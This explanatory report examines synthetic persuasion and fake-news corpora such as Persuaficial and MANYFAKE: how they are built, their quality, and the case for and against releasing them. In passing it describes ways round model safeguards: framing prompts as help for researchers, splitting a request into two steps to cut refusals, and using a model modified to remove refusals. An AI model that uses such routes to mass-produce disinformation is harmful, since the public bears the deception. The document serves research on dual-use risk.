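# Synthetic persuasion and misinformation datasets: consent, licensing and the risk of misuse

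## How researchers generate persuasive and false text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to an instruction. Over the past few years, researchers have used these models to write propaganda, slanted arguments and fake news in bulk, so that they can study such text and build software to detect it. A dataset of texts written by a language model is called a synthetic corpus. Many of the corpora made for this research start from something a person wrote, such as a news paragraph, a diplomat's post or a forum comment. The model paraphrases, rewrites or summarises this source text, and the researchers often publish the results for others to download.

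Persuaficial, which appeared in January 2026, is a corpus of this kind, with about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) created it and asked, in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, whether machine-written persuasion is harder for software to detect than human-written persuasion. They presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego in July 2026.

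### Persuasion, misinformation and propaganda

Persuasive text and false text overlap, but neither implies the other. Modzelewski and colleagues define a text as persuasive if it uses language in a particular way to influence the reader, which includes charity appeals and accurate editorials. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) also count unsuccessful attempts at persuasion. An annotator who marks a text as persuasive is therefore identifying how it is written, not measuring its effect on readers.

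Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation that people spread with intent to deceive. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), a study of articles from about 50 online outlets, treats malicious intent as the defining feature of disinformation. Text that a model writes for an experiment fits this definition poorly, because the researcher who requested it does not intend to deceive anyone. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, avoid this problem by defining fake news according to how it was produced.

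Propaganda is harder to identify than a false claim, which a fact-checker can compare with the record. As Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt point out in *When Agents Persuade* (2026), propaganda often works by picking convenient facts and presenting them with loaded language, name-calling or appeals to fear. Detection software has to learn to recognise these techniques from examples that people have labelled.

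### Why researchers generate the text

Some kinds of text are scarce in datasets on persuasion and misinformation. Jose and colleagues obtained 357 propaganda articles but only 13 others from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a widely used collection of news articles, and some of the rarer techniques had as few as 15 examples. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that datasets of machine-written text remain limited compared with human-written ones. Generating text is an inexpensive way to fill these gaps. For *BharatGather* (2026), a dataset on false news about public events in India, researchers used a model to turn each fact-checked article into one faithful retelling and one false version, partly to balance the two classes.

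The other advantage of generated text is control, which probably matters more for an experiment. Two texts collected from real sources can differ in topic, author, length and technique all at once, so when a detector catches one and misses the other, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. A researcher can instead ask a model to keep a text's message and change only how it is expressed. But this tests the detector on one model's response to one instruction, which may not resemble what a propagandist would post.

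Researchers build some corpora to test models rather than detectors. *Beyond Belief* (2026) uses four models to write misinformation and measures whether models that read it treat it as credible and act on it in simulated tasks. Jose and colleagues had three models write propaganda from the theses of 1,000 news articles to see which rhetorical techniques each would use. They then trained one of the models to produce less propaganda.

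### A taxonomy from 2023

Persuaficial adapts a scheme that predates all of these datasets. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) distinguishes three ways a model can produce false text. In hallucination, a user asks for ordinary news and receives invented names, dates and quotations. In arbitrary generation, the user asks outright for something false, perhaps naming a field or genre. In controllable generation, the user gives the model a passage or sentence to work on.

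In controllable generation, the model paraphrases a misleading passage, rewrites it in a more convincing style, expands a misleading sentence into a full article, or alters the facts in a true passage. All but the last largely preserve the meaning of the source. Chen and Shu used all of these methods to build the LLMFake dataset, generating the text with ChatGPT and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Llama 2 and Vicuna are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download their parameters, run them and retrain them. All of these models are long out of date, but the taxonomy is still in use.

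### Building Persuaficial

Modzelewski and colleagues started from three datasets in which people had already marked or revealed which texts persuade.

The largest part comes from news. For *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) collected 1,612 articles in six languages and labelled more than 37,000 stretches of text with 23 persuasion techniques. The techniques fall into six groups: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. Researchers usually call the dataset SemEval 2023, after the competition that used it. The second source, DIPROMATS 2024, consists of posts on X (formerly Twitter) by diplomats and authorities of China, the United States, Russia and the European Union, labelled for propaganda.

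The third is ChangeMyView, a discussion forum on Reddit. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), a poster sets out an opinion and the reasons for it in at least 500 characters and invites others to argue. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. Chenhao Tan and colleagues turned the forum into a research dataset in *Winning Arguments* (2016), using data from January 2013 to May 2015. They chose it because it shows persuasion in real discussions and the successes are easy to extract. A delta is a simple outcome label, a measurement attached to a text of how far a real person changed their mind after reading it. The label applies only to the comment that earned it, not to a machine's rewrite of that comment.

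From each dataset the team drew 500 persuasive texts in English. They also drew 500 non-persuasive ones, which stayed as their authors wrote them and served as the comparison in the detection tests. Each persuasive text then went to a model with one of four instructions:

- paraphrase the text and keep its persuasive force the same;
- rewrite it so that the persuasion becomes subtler;
- rewrite it so that the persuasion becomes stronger;
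- write a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary of the original.

The set of generation methods clearly draws on Chen and Shu's. It keeps paraphrasing and open-ended writing, splits rewriting into two directions, and omits the method that alters facts, because the content must stay constant. The split in rewriting mattered because detectors most often missed the subtler versions.

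Modzelewski and colleagues generated the text in July 2025 with two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two commercial ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. They chose these models partly for cost and ease of access. As of late 2026, all four are well behind the strongest systems, so the corpus reflects what inexpensive models could write in mid-2025.

The team ran every persuasive source text through all 16 combinations of four instructions and four models. In English, this produced 500 × 3 × 16 = 24,000 texts. The source texts for the other five languages came only from SemEval. The German set is slightly larger than the other four because the German news data had only 420 non-persuasive texts, so the team used 580 persuasive ones to reach a sample of 1,000.

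| Language | Persuasive source texts | Settings | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 (500 from each dataset) | 16 | 24,000 |
| French, Italian, Polish, Russian | 2,000 (500 in each language) | 16 | 32,000 |
| German | 580 | 16 | 9,280 |
| Total | 4,080 | 16 | 65,280 |

Every text in Persuaficial is based on one of 4,080 passages by journalists, officials or Reddit users. In English, the paraphrases and rewrites average between 110 and 118 words, close to the length of the human originals, while the open-ended texts average about 60.

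Two trained annotators read 400 of the English texts and checked whether each one kept to the facts of its source, contained persuasion and followed the instruction. Both annotators passed 88.2% of the texts on all three counts, and most of the failures were small factual errors. On the persuasion criteria alone, the pass rate was 97.69%. An earlier check of 200 one-sentence summaries had found about 91% of them faithful. These are good figures for a machine-made dataset, but they come from checking well under 1% of the corpus, and only in English. Users have to assume that the models performed equally well on the 41,280 texts in other languages.

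### Corpora of false claims

Researchers who build a corpus of false claims also have to make sure that the text is false. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, half of them true and half false, and used models, mainly GPT-5 mini, to expand them into MANYFAKE, a corpus with 6,798 fake news articles. Some articles expand a false statement. Others distort a true claim by changing a detail, pairing it with the wrong context or inventing a context. The team particularly wanted these mixed cases because they believed that the most consequential fake news is seldom entirely false. A cleaning step also removed any notice that a story was fictional.

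Two researchers reviewed a sample of 480 early outputs and flagged 49. Of these, 17 corrected the claim the model was supposed to spread, 7 were refusals to write the story, and another 7 included a statement that the story was fictional. The team filtered such items out of the whole dataset, after which 96% of the sample passed. The reviewers could not confirm whether the remaining stories were true or false.

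For *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) generated 10,278 false passages to feed to groups of AI agents. Each of 1,142 test questions had nine passages: one plain false statement and eight rewrites in styles such as rumour, clickbait and conspiracy. A human audit of 385 passages found that 75.8% were faithful to the false fact and 79.2% to the intended style. A large synthetic corpus can therefore contain many passages that don't match their labels, which limits its value to researchers and presumably to anyone else.

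Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,880 false articles from seven recent frontier models for *VEX-Bench*. The models made up some of the articles on a given topic and produced others by rewriting true articles.

### Persuasion attacks on press releases

While the generated text in Persuaficial repeats the message of its source, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had models argue against the source. They collected 972 press releases from ten American defence and intelligence agencies and laboratories, including the Department of Defense, the research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories. They took 100 releases from each except the intelligence research agency IARPA, which had only 72 at the time. GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 then wrote what Kao and colleagues call persuasion attacks, which are texts that attack a release's main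 points to weaken its message.

The 23 techniques come from the SemEval list. For every release, each of the three models wrote two attacks per technique, one as a press statement and one as a social media post, which gives 972 × 23 × 2 × 3 = 134,136 attacks. Each text is labelled with the technique the model was given, so it needs no annotation, provided that the model used that technique.

Kao and colleagues then counted words associated with moral values. In the GPT-4 attacks, words related to care and protection had the largest share, 0.32 on average. These counts don't show whether such an attack would lower an agency's standing with real readers.

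### What a release may contain

Teams often publish more than the generated texts. Modzelewski and colleagues released their data, code and prompts (the exact instructions they gave the models). Kao and colleagues described the structure of their prompt but withheld the wording on ethical grounds.

Some releases add human judgments. Pauli and colleagues built 2,697 pairs of a short text and a model's rewrite of it, and had three people judge each pair for which version used more persuasive language and by how much. The raters agreed fairly well (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Pauli and colleagues then used the ratings to train a model that scores new pairs, so that new language models can be tested without hiring raters each time.

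A release may include a trained model. *PersuaRealSim*, a simulated social network for studying how bots influence opinion, comes with a model that estimates how persuasive a message is. The model was trained on 46,846 ChangeMyView threads with records of whether people changed their minds. Such a model becomes a reward model when someone uses it to pick the highest-scoring of several replies.

Plain texts can also be used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate a set of examples. The choice of examples therefore decides what the model learns to write. Jose and colleagues used non-propagandistic articles as the examples in one of their methods for reducing propaganda.

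### Permission, licence and reuse

Publishing a synthetic corpus raises the question of whether the journalists, officials and forum users whose words it draws on agreed to this use, and whether anyone needed to ask them. An open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the material, while gated access restricts it to people who register, obtain approval or accept terms of use. It is not obvious how much control either provides once a file is in circulation.

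Research that generates persuasive or false text is dual use, meaning that it can serve a harmful purpose as well as the intended one. Someone could post the texts unchanged or train a model on them. But anyone with a chatbot can already generate persuasive text, so the quantity to estimate is the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

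## Arguments for and against publishing material that can be misused

### Dual use in the life sciences

Biologists faced this question well before AI researchers did. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile modified the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The method might have helped with pest control, but someone could also have tried it on smallpox. Concern about such research led the United States to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004.

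In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose applying the board's approach to language models. They take their definition of "dual use" from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004, rather than from export law, where the term covers goods with both civilian and military applications. The Fink Report's definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Biologists call such work "dual use research of concern". Defining dual use as anything people can use for good or ill would include kitchen knives, so Grinbaum and Adomaitis also consider the scale of the possible harm.

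The best-known dispute in biology began around 2012, when researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They defended the work as preparation for a pandemic, but critics doubted that the benefit justified creating a new and potentially pandemic virus. Restrictions on publication lasted a few months, until the researchers revised their article, but a freeze on federal funding continued until 2017.

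### Criteria for language models

In 2007 the biosecurity board listed seven kinds of experiment that call for extra scrutiny. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each one for generative AI.

| Life-science research that... | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| makes a biological agent or toxin more harmful | highly persuasive disinformation, deepfakes, stronger cyberattacks |
| disrupts immunity or vaccination | models that improve faster than fact-checking tools and watermarks |
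| helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | unpredictable or undetectable behaviour of digital systems |
| makes an agent easier to spread | disguised malicious code or intent, and text produced faster than people can check it |
| changes which hosts an agent can infect | low costs that let more people misuse a model |
| makes a population more susceptible | dependence on generated content and loss of trust in sources |
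| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | new kinds of harm, such as automated phishing tailored to its targets |

Persuaficial fits at least one of these descriptions, since one of its four instructions to the model is to make persuasion harder to detect. But much other work on language models fits them too, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI in general should count as dual use research of concern. A label that broad may prompt researchers to think about misuse, but it doesn't help them decide which files to withhold.

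Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other weaknesses. The biosecurity guidelines had little lasting effect on science, partly because they told biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Strict rules could also shut out less established research teams. Governments mostly enforce such rules through research funding, which the large AI companies don't need. The funding objection applies less to academic datasets. Persuaficial's creators, for example, work at a Polish national research institute and two universities, and one of them acknowledges a grant from the Qatar National Research Fund.

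### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more useful test for a single release, which is whether the published knowledge would help people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it.

The balance of benefit and harm varies greatly between fields. When a researcher reports a flaw in software, the vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publication tends to help defenders, at least if the vendor hears first. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Anyone could use the method immediately, but the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

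Attackers gain from a publication only if they can apply it and could not have worked it out for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For the plain texts in a synthetic corpus, the zone is probably very narrow, because a person who can download a file and post its contents can also ask a chatbot for something similar. The zone is wider for a trained model, which helps people who know how to run a model but can't afford to train one.

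Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and a practical remedy exists. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this often holds for AI, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and a general warning that text may be fake could make readers distrust true reports too. Large platforms can install detection software centrally, but they employ AI researchers who could produce test data themselves. Academics and small organisations therefore probably benefit more from a public corpus than large platforms do.

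Attackers can also act faster than defenders. They can post a downloaded text the same day, whereas a defender has to train a detector, check how often it flags innocent posts and get a platform to use it. This matters less if the attacker could have generated the text anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. They base this on reasoning and comparisons between fields, not on measurements of misuse. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

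### GPT-2 and Grover

Two releases in 2019 brought these arguments into AI research. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on many topics, but withheld the trained weights of the larger versions. It said it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. The company then released the larger versions in stages, up to the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, while looking for signs of misuse.

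Before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full model and put their version online. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make a partial release futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that researchers should consider the whole population of possible wrongdoers, many of whom lack the skill and computing power of the most capable. This is a fair reply to the students' argument, but it no longer applied once their copy was public.

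Other critics thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Within months, users could guide newer models with a headline or other details, which began to remove that limitation. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a line of research by what is likely to follow from it, rather than by one model's weaknesses.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington designed Grover, a steerable model, to write fake news so that they could study the threat and build defences. They published the code for the model and its dataset immediately. At first they sent the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, but they released them to everyone several months later. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders need to know what an attack looks like.

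In experiments, a model that writes fake articles could also help to detect them. But when researchers used the detector to discard the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they then trained the detector on many of those articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider a reason not to make a detector freely available. The same result favours giving defenders plenty of generated text to train on, so a project may need different release policies for its detector and its generated text.

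Neither case shows how much harm the delays prevented. If GPT-2 had little value to propagandists, holding it back for months hindered researchers and protected almost no one.

### A rule for choosing between open and restricted release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, establishes the existing risk, and identifies the existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easy the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

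They also point out that an analyst can measure marginal risk against different baselines, including a more restricted release. That is the relevant baseline for a team that has already built a dataset. But Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Adding the benefits gives a simple rule. A team should release a dataset openly when

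B(open) − B(restricted) > H(open) − H(restricted)

- B(open) is the expected benefit if anyone can download the material. It includes better detectors, replication of the results and research that its creators did not foresee.
- B(restricted) is the expected benefit if only approved people get the material, or if the team withholds the riskiest parts. Time spent on applications and researchers who are turned away both reduce it.
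- H(open) is the marginal risk of open release.
- H(restricted) is the marginal risk that remains under restricted release, including the chance of a leak.

The left side is the added benefit of openness and the right side is its added harm. Benefits and harms that occur under both options cancel out. Modzelewski and colleagues, for instance, would have reported that detectors struggle with subtle persuasion whether or not they released the texts, so neither the scientific value of that finding nor its value to a propagandist counts for or against open data.

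Leaks can defeat restrictions on access. *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) describes how Meta offered its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied, and someone leaked it about a week later. If a leak is nearly certain, the expected harm from restricted release is almost as large as from open release, and the restriction mainly inconveniences honest users. Requiring applications may work better for a small dataset that few people want than it did for a famous model.

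Researchers disagree about how to treat material that others have published or soon will. The physicist Leo Szilard considered keeping his work on the nuclear chain reaction secret, but a French team published a similar discovery. Kapoor and colleagues would count existing material as part of the baseline, which lowers the estimated risk of each new release. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude it. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt, because otherwise every team can justify publishing by saying that others will. Their approach makes sense for setting a common policy, but withholding a single file prevents very little misuse if an equivalent is already online.

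### The cost of regenerating Persuaficial

The most common defence of publishing machine-written text is that any chatbot could write the same thing. If so, H(open) is small for the texts themselves. The cost of regenerating all 65,280 texts in Persuaficial is a rough test of this claim.

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. A token averages about four characters in English, and many other languages need more tokens for the same length. The estimate below assumes three characters per token, which probably overstates the cost. The text lengths are averages from Modzelewski and colleagues, and the instruction length comes from their published prompts.

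| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Characters to write | 16,320 texts per method × (538 + 568 + 605 + 450) | 35.3 million |
| Output tokens | 35.3 million ÷ 3, plus formatting and summaries, rounded up | 13 million |
| Input tokens per text | (about 1,050 characters of instructions + 450 of source text) ÷ 3 | 500 |
| Input tokens in total | 65,280 × 500, plus the summarising step, rounded up | 35 million |

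According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, the company's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest model, costs $0.10 and $0.50.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $280 | $520 | $800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $70 | $130 | $200 |
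| GPT-6 Luna | $3.50 | $6.50 | $10 |

The whole corpus would therefore cost between $10 and $800, or at most about 1.2 cents per text. Providers also charge for any reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a model wrote five tokens of reasoning for every token of finished text, the total would rise to about $3,400 with Astra and $43 with Luna. Requests that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less.

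Prices change quickly, in both directions. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Fortune's *deepseek increases prices for ai services by multiple times* (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the peak price of its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 in August. At either new price, writing 13 million tokens would cost less than $20.

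Commercial models refuse some requests for manipulative text, which could be an obstacle. Modzelewski and colleagues still built the corpus with two commercial models, using prompts that introduced the model as an assistant to persuasion researchers. A propagandist could make the same claim, or use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards through further training. Judged on cost alone, the defence is strong for plain texts in major languages.

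### Whether the supply of text limits propaganda

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in early 2023 that propagandists were not short of text. Lies were already very cheap to produce, so a model that made them cheaper would change little. They noted that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Such use seemed unlikely to have stayed secret, because other misuse had quickly come to light, such as students cheating on homework and chatbot-written submissions flooding a science fiction magazine. They preferred giving people the knowledge and tools to defend themselves against misinformation over trying to control its supply.

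Narayanan and Kapoor said that evidence from the following months should decide whether they were right, and that personalised conversation was probably a bigger threat than cheaper messages. They had supported one of their arguments with a theory that email scammers deliberately write implausible messages to find the most gullible recipients, but withdrew that support in a correction after a researcher with years of fieldwork in the area said the evidence did not back the theory. One reader objected that people in the West who don't belong to minorities may not see how much false content circulates, and described the amount aimed at Central and South Americans living in the United States.

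Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made the economic case on the other side. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, he estimated that a writer earns between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produces 5 to 25 posts in that time. The average cost comes to about $0.44 per post. He then considered a team in which a model drafts posts and a person approves them. Because the model's own cost is tiny, the team is cheaper than a human writer whenever

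α > 1/p

where α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. A person who reviews four times as fast as they write saves money once more than a quarter of the drafts are usable. Across the range of speeds Musser considered plausible, the average threshold was also about 25%. For a campaign of 10 million posts with 75% of drafts usable, he estimated average savings of $3 million, though the plausible range ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

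Musser also expected language models to improve the quality of influence operations. Investigators often recognise these operations by repeated wording and awkward translations, which the models tend to avoid. By August 2023 he cited networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by mistake. These posts weakened the argument from missing evidence within months, although they showed only that people were trying the technology, not that it influenced anyone.

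The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Musser says that running fake accounts and finding the right channels may cost propagandists more than writing does. Some propaganda offices may have little interest in saving money, and others may keep using methods they know. His wage figures come from a handful of reports, nearly all about Russia. So language models probably save propagandists money, but it is uncertain how much more this lets them do.

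This disagreement matters less for a synthetic corpus than for a model. The savings in Musser's analysis come from producing new text on demand, whereas Persuaficial is a fixed set of 65,280 texts, less than 1% of his 10-million-post campaign. At his rate for human-written posts, that many would cost about $29,000, but a propagandist with a chatbot would save only the much smaller cost of regenerating them. Reposting the texts would also be a poor way to run a campaign, because many concern old news or forum debates from more than a decade ago, and a platform could compare suspicious posts with the public file.

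### What a chatbot cannot easily replace

The argument that anyone could regenerate the data is weaker for datasets that include human work. A model can write another 65,000 texts in a few hours, but it can't recreate the judgments of annotators who read the originals. Outcome labels, which record how texts affected readers, are even harder to replace because collecting them takes trials with real readers. A list of techniques ranked by their success with readers would save a propagandist that effort, and a developer could use the same measurements to train a reward model. Labels that only name the technique in a text give much less information about what works.

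The risk of misuse may also depend on the language. Musser expected models to avoid obvious errors that mark a writer as foreign, but thought they might still struggle with the way small communities talk. Someone who doesn't speak a language can't easily tell whether a model's output sounds natural, so a corpus that native speakers have corrected could be valuable to them, especially in a language that models write badly. Persuaficial is a weak example of this risk, since its six languages are all major European ones and people checked only a sample of the English texts.

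Publishing any kind of material is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a developer can stop offering a model's weights but cannot recall the copies that people already have. The same is true of a dataset, even if its creators later discover a dangerous use for it. A team that restricts access at first can still open the files later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This is a good reason to start with restricted access when the added harm is uncertain and a delay would barely hinder researchers. It is a much weaker reason for plain texts that anyone can replace for a few hundred dollars.

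## What recent papers release and how they justify it

Researchers usually explain what they will share, and why, in a short ethics section near the end of a paper. The table below compares seven papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them discussed earlier in this report. The new one, *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025), studies how misinformation changes as it spreads. It used a model to retell claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact over three rounds, from the viewpoints of a Democrat, a Republican and a moderate.

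Unlike the other datasets, MALINT, from *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, contains articles written by people. It is still a useful comparison because its creators discuss misuse openly. The seven papers are a selection that illustrates different kinds of release, so they can't show how common each kind is.

| Source | Material | What the team shares | Reason or risk the team gives |
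|---|---|---|---|
| Modzelewski and colleagues | about 65,000 persuasive texts (Persuaficial) | texts, code and prompts, under an open licence | transparency, reproducibility and responsible reuse |
| MALINT | 1,600 news articles, labelled for disinformation and intent | articles, labels, code and prompts, under an open licence | helps fact-checkers, but could help people write disinformation that is harder to spot |
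| Becker and colleagues | 10,278 false passages (MINT) | passages and code, openly | allows controlled studies and adds little to what a chatbot can write |
| Wang and colleagues | 6,798 fake news articles (MANYFAKE) | prompts in the appendix; the ethics section treats the corpus as a public release | better detection, but the articles could spread misinformation and the findings could help people evade detectors |
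| Jose and colleagues | propaganda and neutral articles for fine-tuning | prompts in the appendix; fine-tuning data on request | for research and development only; the study is at most marginally helpful to malicious actors |
| *Beyond Belief* | 196 false notices that ask the reader to do something | test protocol, scoring rubric and analysis code; notices on request | to minimise misuse |
| Chong and colleagues | 10,170 political claims | code, with prompts in the appendix | a way to stress-test detectors |

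### What the Persuaficial team leaves out

Modzelewski and colleagues open their paper with the concern that people will misuse language models for propaganda and manipulation. In their ethics section, they state that the generated texts contain no personally identifiable information, that trained annotators rather than crowdworkers checked the data, and that nobody with a political or commercial interest influenced the checks. They also discuss the models' energy use, but not whether someone might use the texts to manipulate people. The appendices contain the prompts, the annotation guidelines and detailed results, but no discussion of hostile reuse either.

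The Persuaficial team had probably considered the risk of misuse. Arkadiusz Modzelewski is the first author of both the Persuaficial and MALINT papers, and Giovanni Da San Martino is a co-author of both. The MALINT paper warns that malicious actors might study its dataset to learn what detectors look for, and then write more convincing disinformation. That warning applies at least as well to Persuaficial, which contains 16,320 texts that models wrote when instructed to make persuasion harder to detect.

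The release may still be justified, because plain texts are easy to regenerate and publishing them probably adds little risk. But the team doesn't make this argument, so a reader can't tell whether they judged the risk to be small or never assessed it. They also published the exact prompt that their detectors used. Someone could run that prompt on their own drafts and keep the ones that pass, much as an attacker could have done with the Grover detector. However, withholding the prompt would have kept other researchers from reproducing the scores.

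### How well the stated reasons hold up

Becker and colleagues give the most specific defence of an open release. They say that the passages in MINT concern common sense, ethics test questions and factual trivia, not health or elections, and that each one belongs to a particular test question. They add that the passages offer little beyond what a general-purpose model would write on request.

The defence based on subject matter is stronger than it may look, because a false passage that leads a model to the wrong answer on a trivia question would be of little use in an election campaign, however well written. This defence doesn't depend on what chatbots can do or what they cost, so it would hold even if every model refused to write falsehoods. Wang and colleagues couldn't use it for MANYFAKE, because its eight topics include politics and policy, global affairs, and COVID-19 and public health.

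Becker and colleagues also say that every passage comes with its intended category and validity flags. Two models produced the flags by judging whether each passage contradicts the right answer and supports the intended wrong one. On the factual questions, 26.9% of the passages met both conditions according to both models.

The flags let researchers leave out failed passages, but they are a poor safeguard. On two of the three sets of questions, passages that passed the check reduced a single model's accuracy three to seven times as much as passages that failed it. Someone who wanted to mislead AI systems could therefore use the flags to find the more effective passages. The measurements cover only models, so they don't show which passages would fool people.

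Wang and colleagues discuss the risks more openly than most. They say that malicious actors could spread the articles, and that a large public corpus of false text is likely to remain usable by people outside research even after detectors improve. They also worry that showing which kinds of fake news are hardest to detect might guide people who want to avoid detection.

Some researchers who release synthetic articles argue that they have to expose detectors' weaknesses in order to fix them. This is a good reason to publish the findings, but not to give everyone the articles. A team could report which kinds of article the detectors missed and share the articles only with other researchers. A better reason to release the articles openly is that outsiders need them to check the results and to compare new detectors on the same material.

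The ethics section also omits the prompting method, which may be more useful to a propagandist than the articles. Wang and colleagues found that a model often refused to write a fake story when given a single instruction, but refused far less often when they split the request into two steps. They printed the prompts in an appendix. The articles concern claims that Snopes has already checked, whereas the method could work on a new subject. The method is probably already known to some people, since they adapted it from earlier research, but a release decision should cover methods as well as data.

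### Releasing code or prompts instead of text

A team that worries about publishing false text might publish only the program that generated it, but this would hold back little if the program is easy to run. Chong and colleagues have published their code and prompts, and their account shows that someone would need little to run the code.

The researchers first tried the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, but it often refused. They switched to a version that another user had modified to remove the refusals and posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Starting from 678 PolitiFact claims, they generated 10,170 new ones. Generating and labelling them took about two days, using GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, and one type of data-centre graphics processor through Google's Colab service.

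Anyone who can run the code can produce a similar collection, or give it different claims to start from, including ones from this week's news. In this respect, code is more useful to a propagandist than a fixed set of texts, which goes out of date.

Code is also a poor substitute for the data when another researcher wants to check a result. Models usually generate text partly at random, and Modzelewski and colleagues chose a setting that increases variety, so running their program again would produce a different set of 65,280 texts. A detector might score higher or lower on the new set just by chance. The models may also become unavailable, since a company can retire a commercial model and a Hugging Face user can delete an upload.

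Releasing only the code hinders researchers more than propagandists. A propagandist can still generate persuasive text, but a researcher may be unable to repeat the test without the same text the original team used. A code-only release makes sense when the texts contain something sensitive, such as personal details or accusations against a real person, but it does little to prevent others from generating propaganda.

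Jose and colleagues offer their fine-tuning data only on request, but they published the prompts that produced its machine-written part. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 all followed the propaganda prompt, although several other models refused. The human-written propaganda in the dataset comes from QProp, a public collection of about 51,000 news articles. Someone with QProp, the published prompts and a copy of Llama 3.1 could build a close equivalent without requesting the data.

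The form of the data may be a better reason for caution than its content. For two of the training methods, Jose and colleagues paired propagandistic articles with neutral ones on the same thesis and marked the neutral ones as preferred. Someone could reverse those marks to train a model to prefer the propagandistic versions. But the team doesn't give this as the reason for the restriction, and anyone who rebuilt the articles could pair them too.

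Kao and colleagues withheld the wording of the prompt they used for their attacks on press releases. This would slow a careless imitator a little, but a capable one could probably still write a similar prompt, because the 23 persuasion techniques given to the models come from a published list with definitions.

### Restricting the riskiest part

The condition in *Beyond Belief* fits the material better. The team used two models to write 196 false notices, then tested AI assistants on them. Of these, 79 ask for login details or payments and resemble ordinary scams. The other 117 give false information about schedules, places or procedures. With few changes, a criminal could send a scam notice to people, unlike a trivia passage or an old forum argument.

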